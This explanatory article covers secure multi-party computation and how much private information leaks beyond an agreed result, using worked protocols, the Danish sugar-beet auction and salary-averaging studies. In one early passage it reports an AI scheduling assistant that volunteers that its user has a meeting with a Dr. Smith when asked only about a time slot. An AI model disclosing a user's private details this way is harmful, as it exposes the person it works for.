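# Information leakage beyond an agreed result in multi-agent systems

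## Agents that compute together without a trusted party

Information leakage in a multi-agent system is the spread of private information to agents that do not need it for their common task. The agents can be people, companies, servers or AI assistants that act for someone. Each holds different information, and together they want an answer that depends on all of it, such as an auction price, their average salary or a time when everyone can meet. Ideally, each agent learns the answer and nothing else about the others. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the early 1980s and can achieve that result under stated conditions, but agents that simply talk to one another usually reveal more.

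Suppose three assistants keep the calendars of Ana, Ben and Carla and have to find an hour for a meeting. Ana's assistant proposes Monday at ten, and Ben's declines. It then proposes Tuesday at two, and Carla's declines. Wednesday at three suits everybody. All three assistants needed to learn the agreed time, which also tells them that all three people are free then. None of them needed to learn that Ben is busy on Monday morning or that Carla is busy on Tuesday afternoon, but the exchange disclosed both facts even though every reply was only a yes or no.

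When AI assistants schedule meetings, they can disclose only whether their user is free, or a good deal more. In a sample exchange from *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that serve several users, a coordinating agent asks Avi's assistant about an hour on Wednesday afternoon and invites it to add constraints, preferences or other context. The assistant replies only that Avi is free. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a work on private computation among AI agents, describes the opposite case, in which an assistant turns down a slot and explains that its user has a meeting with a Dr. Smith, although the other side had asked only about the hour.

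The information agents need to share depends on the task. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had language-model assistants fit new meetings into crowded calendars, with a penalty for moving each existing appointment. To find the least disruptive slot, the group has to take into account these penalties and everyone's free and busy hours, but never the reasons people are busy. A calculation can use a number without every participant seeing it, and a whole field of cryptography studies how to do this.

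### The trusted party, and how to do without one

If Ana, Ben and Carla all trusted the same outsider, each of their assistants could send it a calendar. The outsider would pick an hour when everyone is free, announce it and keep the rest secret. Cryptographers call this imaginary outsider the trusted party and assume that nobody can corrupt it. Lindell (2021) points out in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, a survey of the field, that an agent can do little wrong in this arrangement. It receives only the answer, so it can't learn anything else, and since it sends only its input, it can cheat only by choosing a false one.

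An agent's *private input* is information it knows and should keep to itself, such as the calendar in this example or a salary or bid in other settings. The *agreed result* is the output of the joint computation, which the agents have consented to reveal. The *n* agents, with private inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, want to compute *y* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), where *f* is a function they all know and have accepted. An agent that accepts *f* also accepts whatever others can work out from *y*.

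In *secure multi-party computation* (MPC), the agents try to compute *y* without the trusted outsider. They exchange messages under a protocol, which determines each agent's next message from its input, its random choices and the messages it has received. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. According to *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018), the subject stayed mostly theoretical for the next twenty years, and MPC became more than five orders of magnitude faster after the first notable general-purpose implementation in 2004.

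Evans and colleagues call it tedious and error-prone to judge a protocol by listing the things that must not happen, since nobody can tell when the list is complete. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the obvious requirement that bids stay secret is not enough. Under some encryption schemes, a rival can turn an encrypted bid of $100 into a valid encrypted bid of $101 and win without learning the original amount.

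Cryptographers therefore call a protocol secure if an attacker can achieve nothing with it that the same attacker could not achieve against the trusted party. A protocol that allows the $101 trick fails this test, because a trusted party collects all the bids before it sends anything out, so a bidder has nothing to copy from.

An agent's *view* is everything it sees during a run: its input, its random choices and the messages it receives. A *coalition* is a set of agents that pool what they know or coordinate their actions against the others. Cryptographers treat it in proofs as a single attacker that holds all its members' views. The messages reveal nothing beyond the result if the coalition could have produced a convincing imitation of those views using only its own inputs and the result. Cryptographers call the procedure that produces this imitation a *simulator*.

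A *semi-honest* agent follows the protocol but studies what it sees. This covers some realistic cases, such as an assistant that follows the protocol and stores every message on a disk that a thief later copies. A *malicious* agent may deviate in any way, for example by sending wrong messages, stopping halfway or inventing an input. Lindell considers protection against semi-honest agents alone often insufficient today. He also describes an intermediate kind, the *covert* agent, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Protocols designed for covert agents detect cheating with a probability that the designers can set.

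The guarantees a protocol can offer also depend on the size of the coalition. If fewer than half the agents belong to it, and the agents have a channel on which all of them receive the same message, any function can be computed by a protocol that protects the inputs and delivers the result to everyone, even against malicious agents. If the coalition may include half the agents or more, protocols can still protect the inputs but cannot guarantee that everyone receives the result, because the coalition can collect it and quit before the others have theirs. This is always the case when two agents compute together and one distrusts the other. If Ben's assistant distrusts both of its counterparts, it can protect Ben's calendar but cannot be sure of learning when the meeting is.

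### The Danish sugar-beet auction

On 14 January 2008, three laptops in Denmark computed the price at which farmers would trade the right to grow sugar beets. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues (2009), who built the system, write in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* that it was, to their knowledge, the first large-scale practical application of MPC.

Several thousand Danish farmers grew beets under contract to Danisco, the country's only beet processor. After the EU sharply reduced its support for the crop, the contracts needed to move to the farms where growing beets was still profitable. The organisers chose a double auction, in which each buyer states how much he would buy at every possible price, each seller states how much he would sell, and all trade takes place at the price where total demand meets total supply. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* gives the example of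 a bidder who offers to buy 100 tons at any price up to 700 kroner and 300 tons at any price up to 400.

A schedule like that gives away a lot about a farm's productivity and finances. Danisco was renegotiating contracts with the same farmers, who would have been reluctant to see it run the auction; even an unfounded fear of misuse could have changed how they bid. Danisco, for its part, administered the contracts and in some cases held them as security for farmers' debts, so an auction run by the growers' association, DKS, was no good either. A consultancy would have been very expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on whether its security policy was satisfactory. (The comparison of costs flatters MPC somewhat. Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that one could put it down to a research team having done the work for free.)

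So three servers took the auctioneer's place, one each for Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the research project behind the system. Farmers typed their bids into a small program, which encrypted them in such a way that each server could recover only its own *share* of every number. The underlying technique, Shamir secret sharing, needs only school geometry when there are three servers. Suppose a farmer wants 100 tons at some price. His program picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 100 and has a random slope, say 37. The heights of the line at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 137, 174 and 211, and each server gets one of them. Two points fix a line, so any two servers could find the 100. One server cannot, because it does not know the slope. (The actual system did its arithmetic modulo a 65-bit prime number, so that a single share fits every possible quantity equally well.)

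The servers can add the farmers' numbers without revealing them. If a second farmer wants 300 tons and his program picks a slope of 15, the servers receive 315, 330 and 345. Each server adds its two shares, which gives 452, 504 and 556. These three points lie on a line that crosses the axis at 400, the total demand. Comparing total demand with total supply takes more steps. The servers subtract one set of shares from the other, mask the difference with a large random number that none of them knows, and reveal only the masked result. They then use that result and further shares to compute which total is larger.

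The system allowed 4,000 possible prices. Since demand falls and supply rises as the price goes up, the servers could use binary search. They compared total demand with total supply at the middle price, discarded the half of the range that could not contain the answer, and repeated this about twelve times. The outcome of each comparison became public, but this revealed nothing beyond the final price, because anyone who knows that price can infer on which side of it demand exceeded supply. The auction involved 1,229 bidders and roughly nine million separate numbers. The computation took about half an hour, according to ERCIM News, and production rights for around 25,000 tons changed hands.

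*First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (Copenhagen Business School, 2008) described the auction's decrypted output as the final price and the list of buyers and sellers. The technical account adds that the servers revealed the quantity each bidder would buy or sell at the clearing price, and also some marginal bids, which could help settle the price if no price balanced supply and demand exactly. All of this belongs to the agreed result, since the auction could hardly have taken effect without it. The rest of each farmer's schedule stayed secret.

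Bogetoft and colleagues had considered a cheaper design that would have revealed the farmers' bid schedules but not their names. One organisation would collect the bids, encrypted so that only a second could read them, shuffle them and pass them on. The second would decrypt them and compute the price. Nobody would know who had bid what, but the second organisation would see how much the farmers as a group wanted to trade at every price, not just the one computed. A monopolist such as Danisco could in principle use that information, for instance to set the price of expanding or reducing processing capacity.

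The farmers in the sugar-beet auction had to trust at least two of the three servers. MPC can in principle let each party trust only a subset of the participants, "possibly only themselves", as Peter Bogetoft said in the Copenhagen Business School announcement. But the auction's security proof covers only a coalition of one server and any number of farmers, provided that all of them follow the protocol. A farmer who worried only about Danisco had to rely on both DKS and SIMAP to keep their shares from it, because Danisco could have opened every bid by combining its own shares with those of either one.

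They also had to trust the servers to run the right program, because the designers chose the semi-honest model. None of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of an active attack, and none wanted the responsibility of storing the bids. With this model, each could, in the designers' words, "choose not to know". The designers worked out a defence against malicious bidders but left it out of the deployed system, since a cheat would have had to reverse-engineer the bidding program to attack, and farmers had an interest in the auction working. These judgements seem sensible for people who would go on doing business with one another, but they would be harder to defend among strangers.

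Later systems run at a far larger scale. Divvi Up (2026) splits each client's measurement into shares for two separate organisations and reveals only the aggregate. It reports 4.5 billion contributions in more than three years of continuous operation. To protect against malicious clients, it has clients attach proofs that their hidden inputs are valid.

### Where more than the result gets out

Agents can leak, or extract, more than they agreed to reveal by several routes, and a secure protocol closes only some of them.

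- The result itself can be too informative: in an example of Lindell's, two people compute the average of their salaries, and each can then work out exactly what the other earns.
- An agent can choose its input for what the answer will disclose, since MPC does not by itself stop anyone from entering a false salary or an invented calendar.
- Agents can pool their views, as any two of the auction's three servers could have done to read the bids.
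- An agent can hide signals in choices that the protocol leaves open to it, such as its random numbers, so that an accomplice reads a secret in messages that look perfectly correct.
- Side channels, such as how long a run takes or how large its messages are, can carry information that appears nowhere in the messages' contents.
- And agents that negotiate in ordinary language can write messages that say too much, like the assistant that mentioned Dr. Smith.

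## What it means to reveal nothing but the result

Five agents arranged in a ring want to know the sum of their private inputs, which are 4, 7, 1, 9 and 5. They all know in advance that the sum is below 100. Agent 1 picks a random mask between 0 and 99, say 50, adds its own 4 and passes 54 to agent 2. Agent 2 adds 7 and passes on 61, agent 3 passes on 62, and agent 4 passes on 71. Agent 5 returns 76 to agent 1, which subtracts the mask and announces the total, 26. The agents add modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, so with a mask of 98, agent 2 would have received 2 instead of 102.

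Agent 3 sees the announced total, its own input and the number 61, which is the sum of the first two agents' inputs and the mask. Since agent 1 was equally likely to pick any mask, agent 3 was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 99, whatever the first two inputs were. Agent 3 therefore learns nothing about those inputs from the 61.

With ordinary addition, agent 3 would have learned something about the other agents' inputs. With a mask of 98, it would have received 109, and because no mask exceeds 99, it could have concluded that the inputs of agents 1 and 2 add up to at least 10. It still could not have read either input. A rule that only forbids reading the inputs would allow this leak, so cryptographers needed a stricter one.

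### The simulation definition

*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on security proofs, explains the difficulty using the simpler case of encryption. An eavesdropper may already know something about an encrypted message, such as that it is in English, and no encryption scheme can take that knowledge away. Security therefore cannot mean that she knows nothing about the message. Instead, cryptographers compare an eavesdropper who receives the ciphertext with one who receives only the message's length. If the second can work out about as much as the first, the ciphertext revealed nothing more than the length.

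For a joint computation, they compare a coalition that took part in the run with a simulator that did not. Let *X* be the coalition's inputs, *y* the agreed result and *V* the coalition's view. A protocol is secure against semi-honest agents if it delivers the correct result and if, for every permitted coalition, there is an efficient simulator *S* such that, whatever inputs the agents hold,

*S*(*X*, *y*) ≈ *V*.

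The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell a simulated view from a real one. More exactly, for every efficient test *D* that answers 0 or 1, the difference |Pr[*D*(*V*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*S*(*X*, *y*)) = 1]| is negligible: it falls below 1/*p*(*k*) for every polynomial *p* once *k* is large enough. Here *k* is the security parameter, which sets such things as the length of the keys. (This form suits functions with a single definite answer, such as a sum.)

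Simulators for the ring are easy to write. The simulator for agent 3 receives 1 and 26 and outputs them with a random number from 0 to 99. This output has exactly the same distribution as agent 3's real view. Agent 1's view includes both the mask it chose and the number that came back, so its simulator must keep the two consistent. It receives 4 and 26, draws a random mask and adds 26 to get the returning number. If it drew both numbers independently, anyone could subtract the mask from the returning number and see that the total was wrong.

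This guarantee is much stronger than keeping inputs unreadable. It covers any question a coalition might ask about the other agents: whether an input is even, whether two agents hold the same number, whether agent 5 has more than agent 1. If the coalition could answer any of these better from its view than from its inputs and the result alone, that answer could be used to tell real views from simulated ones.

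When the function involves chance, the simulated view and everyone's outputs, taken together, have to match the real view and outputs. Lindell's example is a function that pools two parties' lists and gives each party its own independent random sample. A faulty protocol could give both parties the same sample. Each party's view would pass if checked alone, because it would contain a random sample, but each party would know exactly what the other had received.

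### Two agents compare notes

The ring protocol passes the test for any single agent, but it fails if agents 2 and 4 pool their views. Agent 2 passed on 61 and agent 4 received 62, so the difference, 1, is agent 3's input. From the result alone, they could have worked out only that the other three inputs sum to 26 − 7 − 9 = 10.

No simulator exists for this pair. Suppose that in a second run agent 3 holds 2 instead of 1 and agent 5 holds 4 instead of 5. The sum is still 26, and agents 2 and 4 still hold 7 and 9, so a simulator would receive the same numbers in both runs and would have to produce the same kind of view. But the number that actually reaches agent 4 is always 8 more than the number that reaches agent 2 in the original run, and always 9 more in the second, so no single simulator can match both.

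Any agent's two neighbours can do the same to it, so five of the ten possible pairs can break the protocol. Agents 2 and 5 can do it even to agent 1, the only agent that knows the mask. The 54 that agent 2 received and the 76 that agent 5 sent both include the mask, so subtracting 76 from 54 cancels it. Adding the total, 26, then gives agent 1's value, 4.

Applying the definition would have exposed this immediately, because it covers every coalition of players. *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) already stated its privacy condition for every subset of the players. In its example of computing a sum, a coalition should be able to compute essentially only the sum of the other players' inputs.

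### Splitting each input into shares

Additive secret sharing repairs the protocol. Each agent splits its input into five random-looking shares, picking four at random and choosing the fifth so that all five add up to the input modulo 100. Agent 3, for example, splits its 1 into 38, 71, 5, 64 and 23, which add up to 201, which is 1 modulo 100. Each agent keeps one share and sends each of the others to a different agent over a private channel.

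| Input of | Share for agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent 1: 4 | 12 | 85 | 40 | 33 | 34 |
| Agent 2: 7 | 60 | 9 | 77 | 18 | 43 |
| Agent 3: 1 | 38 | 71 | 5 | 64 | 23 |
| Agent 4: 9 | 91 | 26 | 52 | 80 | 60 |
| Agent 5: 5 | 47 | 3 | 88 | 15 | 52 |
| Published total | 48 | 94 | 62 | 10 | 12 |

Each agent then adds up the column of shares it holds and publishes the total. The five totals add up to 226, which is 26 modulo 100.

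Agents 2 and 4 now hold two of agent 3's shares, 71 and 64, which are just random numbers. The published totals don't help them either. In the earlier imagined run, where agent 3 holds 2 and agent 5 holds 4, suppose the share that agent 3 kept is 6 instead of 5, and the share that agent 5 sent to agent 3 is 87 instead of 88. The total of that column is still 62, and every number that agents 2 and 4 can see is the same, so they cannot tell the two runs apart.

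A simulator for the pair receives 7, 9 and 26, invents three other inputs that sum to 10, such as 10, 0 and 0, and runs all five agents by itself. It then prints what agents 2 and 4 would have seen. Nobody can tell from this output that the three inputs were invented.

The same argument works for larger coalitions. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, proved that *n* agents can compute any linear function, such as a sum or a weighted average, with privacy against coalitions of up to *n* − 1. Sharing needs forty messages, twenty for the shares and twenty to send every total to everyone, while the ring needs nine, counting the announcement to each of the other four agents. The channels also have to be private, because an eavesdropper who read all of agent 3's incoming shares could subtract them from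 its published total and recover the share agent 3 had kept.

### Agents that break the rules

So far everyone has followed the protocol. Suppose instead that agent 5 waits until the others have published 48, 94, 62 and 10. It adds its own column total of 12 and learns the sum is 26. Then it publishes 18 instead of 12, and the other four believe the sum is 32.

With a trusted party, the agent could also have produced 32 by claiming an input of 11 instead of 5, but it would have had to choose the 11 before it knew anything about the sum. In the sharing protocol, it can make the answer 32 whatever inputs the others hold. The protocol therefore protects only against semi-honest agents.

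A simulated view is not enough when agents are malicious. Lindell points out that a malicious agent may ignore the input it was given, so there may be no fixed *y* to give the simulator, and that it may try to falsify the result as well as learn something. His definition, written for two parties, compares a whole run of the real protocol with an ideal run that uses a trusted party. In the ideal run, the honest party sends its input to the trusted party, and the attacker either sends any input of the same length or gives up. The trusted party computes both results and sends the attacker its own. The attacker then decides whether the honest party receives its result or a notice that the run has stopped. A protocol is secure if, for every efficient attacker on the real protocol, some efficient attacker in the ideal run produces an indistinguishable outcome. The outcome includes what the honest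 party receives, so a falsified result counts as a failure even if nothing leaked.

Proving this requires a simulator that works out from the attacker's messages which input the attacker is effectively using, submits that input to the trusted party, and then produces a view that fits the result it gets back.

What a protocol reveals can depend heavily on whether the parties follow its rules. In *oblivious transfer*, a basic tool, a sender holds two secret bits and a receiver obtains one of its choice without the sender learning which. Goldreich and colleagues built it from a *trapdoor function*, which anyone can compute but only someone with a secret key can reverse. The sender publishes the function and keeps the key. The receiver sends two values, one made by applying the function to a number it knows and the other picked at random, which it can't reverse. The sender reverses both values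 and masks each secret with a hard-to-guess bit from a different result. The receiver can compute only one of those bits, so it can unmask only one secret.

A receiver that makes both values by applying the function can remove both masks and read both secrets. The sender cannot detect this, because the two values look random either way.

Goldreich and colleagues deal with malicious agents by making each agent prove that it is following the rules. At the start, the agents fix their inputs in encoded form and give each other encrypted random numbers. From then on, each agent attaches a *zero-knowledge proof* to every message it sends. The proof convinces the others that an honest agent would have sent the same message, without revealing the sender's input. A malicious agent can then do little more than a semi-honest one, apart from quitting the protocol.

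### How large a coalition can be

The coalitions a protocol can withstand depend on how they behave and on whether we assume that some computations are too hard to carry out. The two classic papers establish the limits for protocols that can compute any function and always finish.

| | Semi-honest coalition | Malicious coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor functions exist | Any size (4 of 5 agents) | Fewer than half (2 of 5) |
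| No such assumption, private channels | Fewer than half (2 of 5) | Fewer than a third (1 of 5) |

The top row comes from Goldreich and colleagues, and the bottom row from Ben-Or and colleagues, who mention that Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently found essentially the same results. Protocols in the bottom row stay private even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. In *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors*, Beaver raised the malicious limit in that row to fewer than half the agents, given a channel on which every agent hears the same message.

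The need for an honest majority in the bottom row comes from multiplication. Suppose that three servers share the secrets 2 and 3 by Shamir's method, as in the Danish auction. Their points on the two lines are 3, 4, 5 and 5, 7, 9. If each server multiplies its two shares, the servers get 15, 28 and 45. These lie on a parabola that crosses the axis at 6, the correct product, but it takes three points to fix a parabola instead of two. In general, a scheme that withstands *t* colluding agents uses curves of degree *t*. A product has degree 2*t*, and its recovery takes 2*t* + 1 agents, so *t* has to be less than half of *n*. (Before they go on, the agents also have to bring the degree back down and mix in fresh randomness, since a product of two random curves is not itself a random curve.)

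Addition doesn't raise the degree, which is why sums escape the limit.

Ben-Or and colleagues say that some functions require the honest majority, whatever method is used. In their example, two agents hold one bit each and want to know whether at least one of the bits is 1. Let *a*(*u*, *t*) and *b*(*v*, *t*) be the two agents' contributions to the probability of a conversation *t* when they hold the bits *u* and *v*. The probability of the conversation is the product of these contributions, because each agent's messages depend only on its own bit, its own random choices and what has been said so far.

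An agent that holds a 1 already knows the answer and should learn nothing about the other bit. Each conversation must therefore have the same probability for the inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). So *a*(0, *t*) = *a*(1, *t*) and *b*(0, *t*) = *b*(1, *t*) for any conversation *t* that can occur with these inputs. But then *t* is just as likely for (0, 0), and the agents cannot tell that the answer is no instead of yes. Any protocol must therefore either give wrong answers or leak. The same argument applies to larger groups if each half of the group is treated as one agent.

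Trapdoor functions offer a way round this argument, because they allow conversations that differ in principle but that no feasible computation can tell apart.

The limit of a third exists because dishonest agents can report false shares. Suppose four agents hold points on a line and one of them lies about its point. Three points still lie on the true line, while any other line can pass through at most one honest point and the false one. The agents can therefore identify the true line without knowing who lied. With three agents and one liar, each pair of points gives a different line, and the agents cannot tell which is the true one.

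Permitted coalitions can be defined by who their members are, with no limit on size. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* lists them, and each entry names the agents that an attacker may control completely and those whose information it may only read. The condition in the sugar-beet auction, one server and any number of farmers, was a simple case of such a rule.

### Quitting before the others have the answer

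Once agent 5 has seen the other four totals, it can also choose to publish nothing. It then knows that the sum is 26, while the others have only four totals that add up to 14 and cannot work out the sum without agent 5's total. A protocol is *fair* if a coalition cannot get the result while the honest agents go without it. Lindell's definition does not require fairness, since his trusted party gives the attacker the result first. Cryptographers call this weaker guarantee *security with abort*, and it still protects the inputs. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, a summary by Goldreich and colleagues of their result, adds that the others detect the players who stop the run.

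When half the agents may be dishonest, no protocol can guarantee fairness in every case. Cleve showed this in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* for two agents that want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. One of them can always bias the other's coin by an amount of the order of 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of rounds. It follows the protocol but keeps checking how the coin would come out, and quits early if it dislikes the result. Roughly, the two agents begin with no common coin and end with one, so at least one of the *r* rounds must make a noticeable difference, and whoever sees that difference first can quit. More rounds make the bias smaller but never remove it. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the attack doesn't depend on breaking any.

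With an honest majority, the group can carry on without agents that quit. Suppose the five agents share their inputs by Shamir's method so that any three shares are enough to reconstruct an input. If agents 4 and 5 disappear halfway, the other three can still finish. Goldreich and colleagues use this approach for malicious agents. If one stops, the others reconstruct its input and random numbers and compute its remaining messages themselves.

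But three agents that can rebuild a missing input can rebuild any input. With additive sharing, no three of the other agents can learn agent 3's number, but a single agent can stop the run. Shamir's method with a threshold of three lets the run continue after losing two agents, but any three that collude can learn every input. I expect most groups to care more about one of these dangers than the other, but no threshold removes both.

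### What the definition leaves out

If agents 1 to 4 pool their inputs, they can subtract 21 from 26 and learn that agent 5 holds 5. This doesn't violate the definition, because they could do the same if a trusted party had announced the sum. The simulator for these four receives 4, 7, 1, 9 and 26, calculates the missing 5 and runs the protocol with the true inputs. How much a result reveals depends on the function, which the definition takes as given. Goldreich and colleagues note that in the extreme case where the agents agree to compute the list of all their inputs, any protocol meets the privacy condition, because the result itself reveals every input.

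The definition also doesn't require the inputs to be true. The encoding that Goldreich and colleagues require at the start prevents an agent from changing its input later but doesn't ensure that the input is true.

The definition also assumes the worst about dishonest agents, which Goldreich and colleagues allow to cooperate undetected. This is a cautious assumption when the aim is to protect honest agents' inputs. But the definition doesn't help an organiser who wants to keep rival bidders from colluding, because a protocol can meet it and still carry hidden signals between bidders.

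A proof of security doesn't cover how long a reply took or how much power a machine drew, because neither is part of an agent's view. Lindell writes that some leakage of input length is unavoidable, as it is with encryption, and his definition assumes that the parties know the lengths of all inputs. To hide how many appointments its user has, an agent must pad the calendar to a fixed size before the protocol starts.

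The basic definition covers one run at a time. Lindell presents a theorem that lets designers use a secure protocol as a step in a larger one, as if a trusted party carried it out, provided that nothing else runs during that step. Agents that take part in several computations at once need protocols that meet a stricter definition, *universal composability*. These protocols are less efficient and require more assumptions about how the system was set up.

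## What the agreed result itself gives away

Even a perfectly secure protocol allows *output leakage*, meaning anything an attacker can infer about a private input from the agreed result and its own input. If two people compute their average salary, each can work out the other's exactly, but an average over a thousand people reveals almost nothing about any one salary. Cryptographers have mostly left participants to decide how much output leakage they can accept.

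To compare functions, the participants need a number. The usual one is based on *entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about a value. If *X* equals *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Entropy, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer has to ask to find out a value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. Output leakage is the number of bits by which an input's entropy drops once the attacker knows the result and takes its own input into account.

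*Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2018) divides the participants into attackers, targets and spectators. The attackers work together to learn the targets' inputs, and the spectators are everyone else. The spectators' inputs protect the targets, because the attackers don't know those inputs and so can't tell how much each target or spectator contributed to the result.

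Let *a* be the attackers' inputs and *T* the target's. Each possible result *y* would leave the attackers with some uncertainty about *T*. The *attackers' weighted average entropy* is the average of these amounts over all results, weighted by how likely each one is:

awae(*a*) = Σ Pr[*y* | *a*] · H(*T* | *a*, *y*).

The output leakage is H(*T*) − awae(*a*).

### Two dice

An attacker, a target and a spectator each roll a die in secret, and a secure protocol announces the total. The attacker subtracts its own roll to get the sum of the other two. If that sum is 12, both rolls must be sixes, but if it is 7, the target's roll could still be anything from 1 to 6.

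| Sum of the other two dice | Values the target's die could have | Bits left | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 or 12 | 1 | 0 | 2/36 |
| 3 or 11 | 2 | 1 | 4/36 |
| 4 or 10 | 3 | 1.585 | 6/36 |
| 5 or 9 | 4 | 2 | 8/36 |
| 6 or 8 | 5 | 2.322 | 10/36 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.585 | 6/36 |

The weighted average of the bits left is 1.896. The target's die started with 2.585 bits, so the result has leaked 0.689.

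### Average salaries

From 2015 to 2017, researchers used MPC to study the gender pay gap in the Boston area. The designers advised using at least five contributors but did not calculate how much information the result would reveal with five. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) did that calculation in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*.

Anyone who knows the number of contributors can turn an average into a sum, so they studied sums. Let *R* be the total of the spectators' inputs. After the attacker learns the sum, the entropy left in a single target's input is

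H(*T*) + H(*R*) − H(*T* + *R*).

With the dice, this gives 2.585 + 2.585 − 3.274 = 1.896, as before. The attacker can always subtract their own input, so it doesn't appear in the formula, and entering a false salary gains them nothing. With other functions, though, a well-chosen input can reveal a great deal.

Baccarini and colleagues tried four distributions of inputs: uniform, Poisson, normal and log-normal. The log-normal distribution has a long tail of high values and is the usual model for salaries, so they took its parameters from real pay data. The distribution of a sum of log-normal values has no exact formula, so they approximated it with another log-normal distribution. With about four or more spectators, the number of bits lost was almost the same for all four input distributions. Sums of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the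 individual values, which helps explain this result.

If all inputs follow the same normal distribution, the loss for *t* targets and *n* spectators is exactly

½ log₂(1 + *t*/*n*).

A single target loses 0.5 bits with one spectator, 0.13 with five and 0.03 with 24, regardless of how widely the salaries are spread. If an attacker's uncertainty about a salary had a standard deviation of $10,000 beforehand, it would be about $7,070 afterwards with one spectator, $9,130 with five and $9,800 with 24.

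With the real salary parameters, an input has slightly more than 3 bits of entropy. The target loses less than 5% of that when there are five spectators, and 1% when there are 24. In the setup most favourable to the attacker, the target loses about 0.7 bits.

Baccarini and colleagues report these percentages because they are easier to explain to contributors than bits. But the loss in bits is safer to compare, since the percentages depend on the starting entropy. Uniform 8-bit inputs, for example, needed only two spectators to keep the loss within 5% and nine to keep it within 1%. For salaries, the starting entropy depends on the unit. Counting in units a tenth as large adds 3.3 bits to the starting entropy but doesn't change the number of bits lost, so the same leak, as a percentage, is about half as large.

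### Asking again

The Boston researchers repeated their computation a year later with more participants. If salaries hardly changed that year, an attacker can combine the two results.

How much a second run reveals depends on who takes part in it. If exactly the same people return, the second average is the same as the first and reveals nothing new. If the target returns among ten entirely new spectators, the second run reveals nearly as much new information about the target's salary as the first did. A target who returns is therefore better off if the others do too. But someone who drops out is worse off if all the others stay, because the attacker can subtract the second total from the first to get the missing salary.

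Baccarini and colleagues calculated the further loss for runs with ten spectators each, as a share of the loss from the first run.

| Spectators who stay | Target takes part twice | Target takes part once |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40% | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| 60% | 23.5% | 52.3% |

Replacing half the spectators protects both kinds of target equally, and it is the safest choice if the organisers don't know who will come back. When half are replaced, the further loss is 30% with six spectators per run and 32% with 24.

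For a single run, Baccarini and colleagues recommend at least six contributors who are not working with the attacker, including the target, to keep the loss within 5%, and at least 25 to keep it within 1%. For two runs with about half the spectators replaced, they recommend eight and 34, which leaves some margin if 40% or 60% stay instead. Organisers should exclude everyone who might conspire from the count, so if ten of thirty contributors might, the relevant number is twenty. In a later version of the study, Baccarini and colleagues extended the analysis to three or more runs and found that the best arrangement depends on the overlap between each pair of runs.

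### When an average hides a bad outcome

Although the average loss is 0.689 bits, the attacker learns the target's roll for certain when the target and the spectator both roll a six. The risk also depends on what the target rolled. A target that rolls a 1 or a 6 keeps 1.582 bits on average, while one that rolls a 3 or a 4 keeps 2.136. Baccarini and colleagues found the same pattern with inputs from 0 to 15, where values near either end were less protected than those in the middle.

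Ah-Fat and Huth also defined a measure that a target can calculate for its own input. Baccarini and colleagues prefer the attackers' average, because the organisers have to choose a safe setup before they know anyone's input. They also point out that someone who stayed away after calculating their personal risk might reveal something by doing so.

Their salary figures assume that everyone's pay comes from the same distribution. In the later version, they let three groups differ by 10% in either direction, and the required number of spectators rose only slightly, from five to six and from 24 to 27. A company boss differs from the staff by much more than that. Suppose an attacker takes part with five colleagues and the boss. The attacker knows that each colleague earns between $40,000 and $60,000 and thinks that the boss earns somewhere between $100,000 and $2 million. After subtracting its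 own salary from the total, it is left with $1.25 million. The five colleagues account for $200,000 to $300,000 of this, so the boss earns between $950,000 and $1.05 million. The boss had five spectators, as many as the 5% target requires. (Baccarini and colleagues themselves mention that the log-normal curve describes only about 99% of earners.)

Even where the average is correct, entropy can be a poor guide to how easily an attacker could guess an input. Suppose a landlord's agent and a tenant's agent compute how far the tenant's income falls short of the landlord's minimum, and the result is 0 if the income meets it. There are 1,000 equally likely incomes, of which 100 are below the minimum. The result lowers the entropy of the income from 9.97 bits to an average of 8.83, a loss of only 11%. But the one tenant in ten who is below the minimum has revealed their exact income.

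*Min-entropy* is based on the attacker's chance of guessing the input on the first try. If the best guess is right with probability *v*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *v*. After the computation, *v* is the average chance of a correct guess over all possible results. The landlord's chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 101 in 1,000, so the min-entropy falls from 9.97 bits to 3.31. This drop reflects the danger to the tenant much better than the 11% did.

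For the dice, the attacker's chance of guessing the target's roll rises from 1 in 6 to 11 in 36, or from 17% to 31%. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2019) studies results that are weighted sums of a target's and a spectator's number. If every value of the two numbers is equally likely, the min-entropy left depends only on how many different results are possible. Two dice can fall in 36 ways but have only 11 different sums, so the attacker's chance is 11 in 36. If the protocol announced the target's roll plus six times the spectator's, there would be 36 different results, and the attacker would always know the target's roll.

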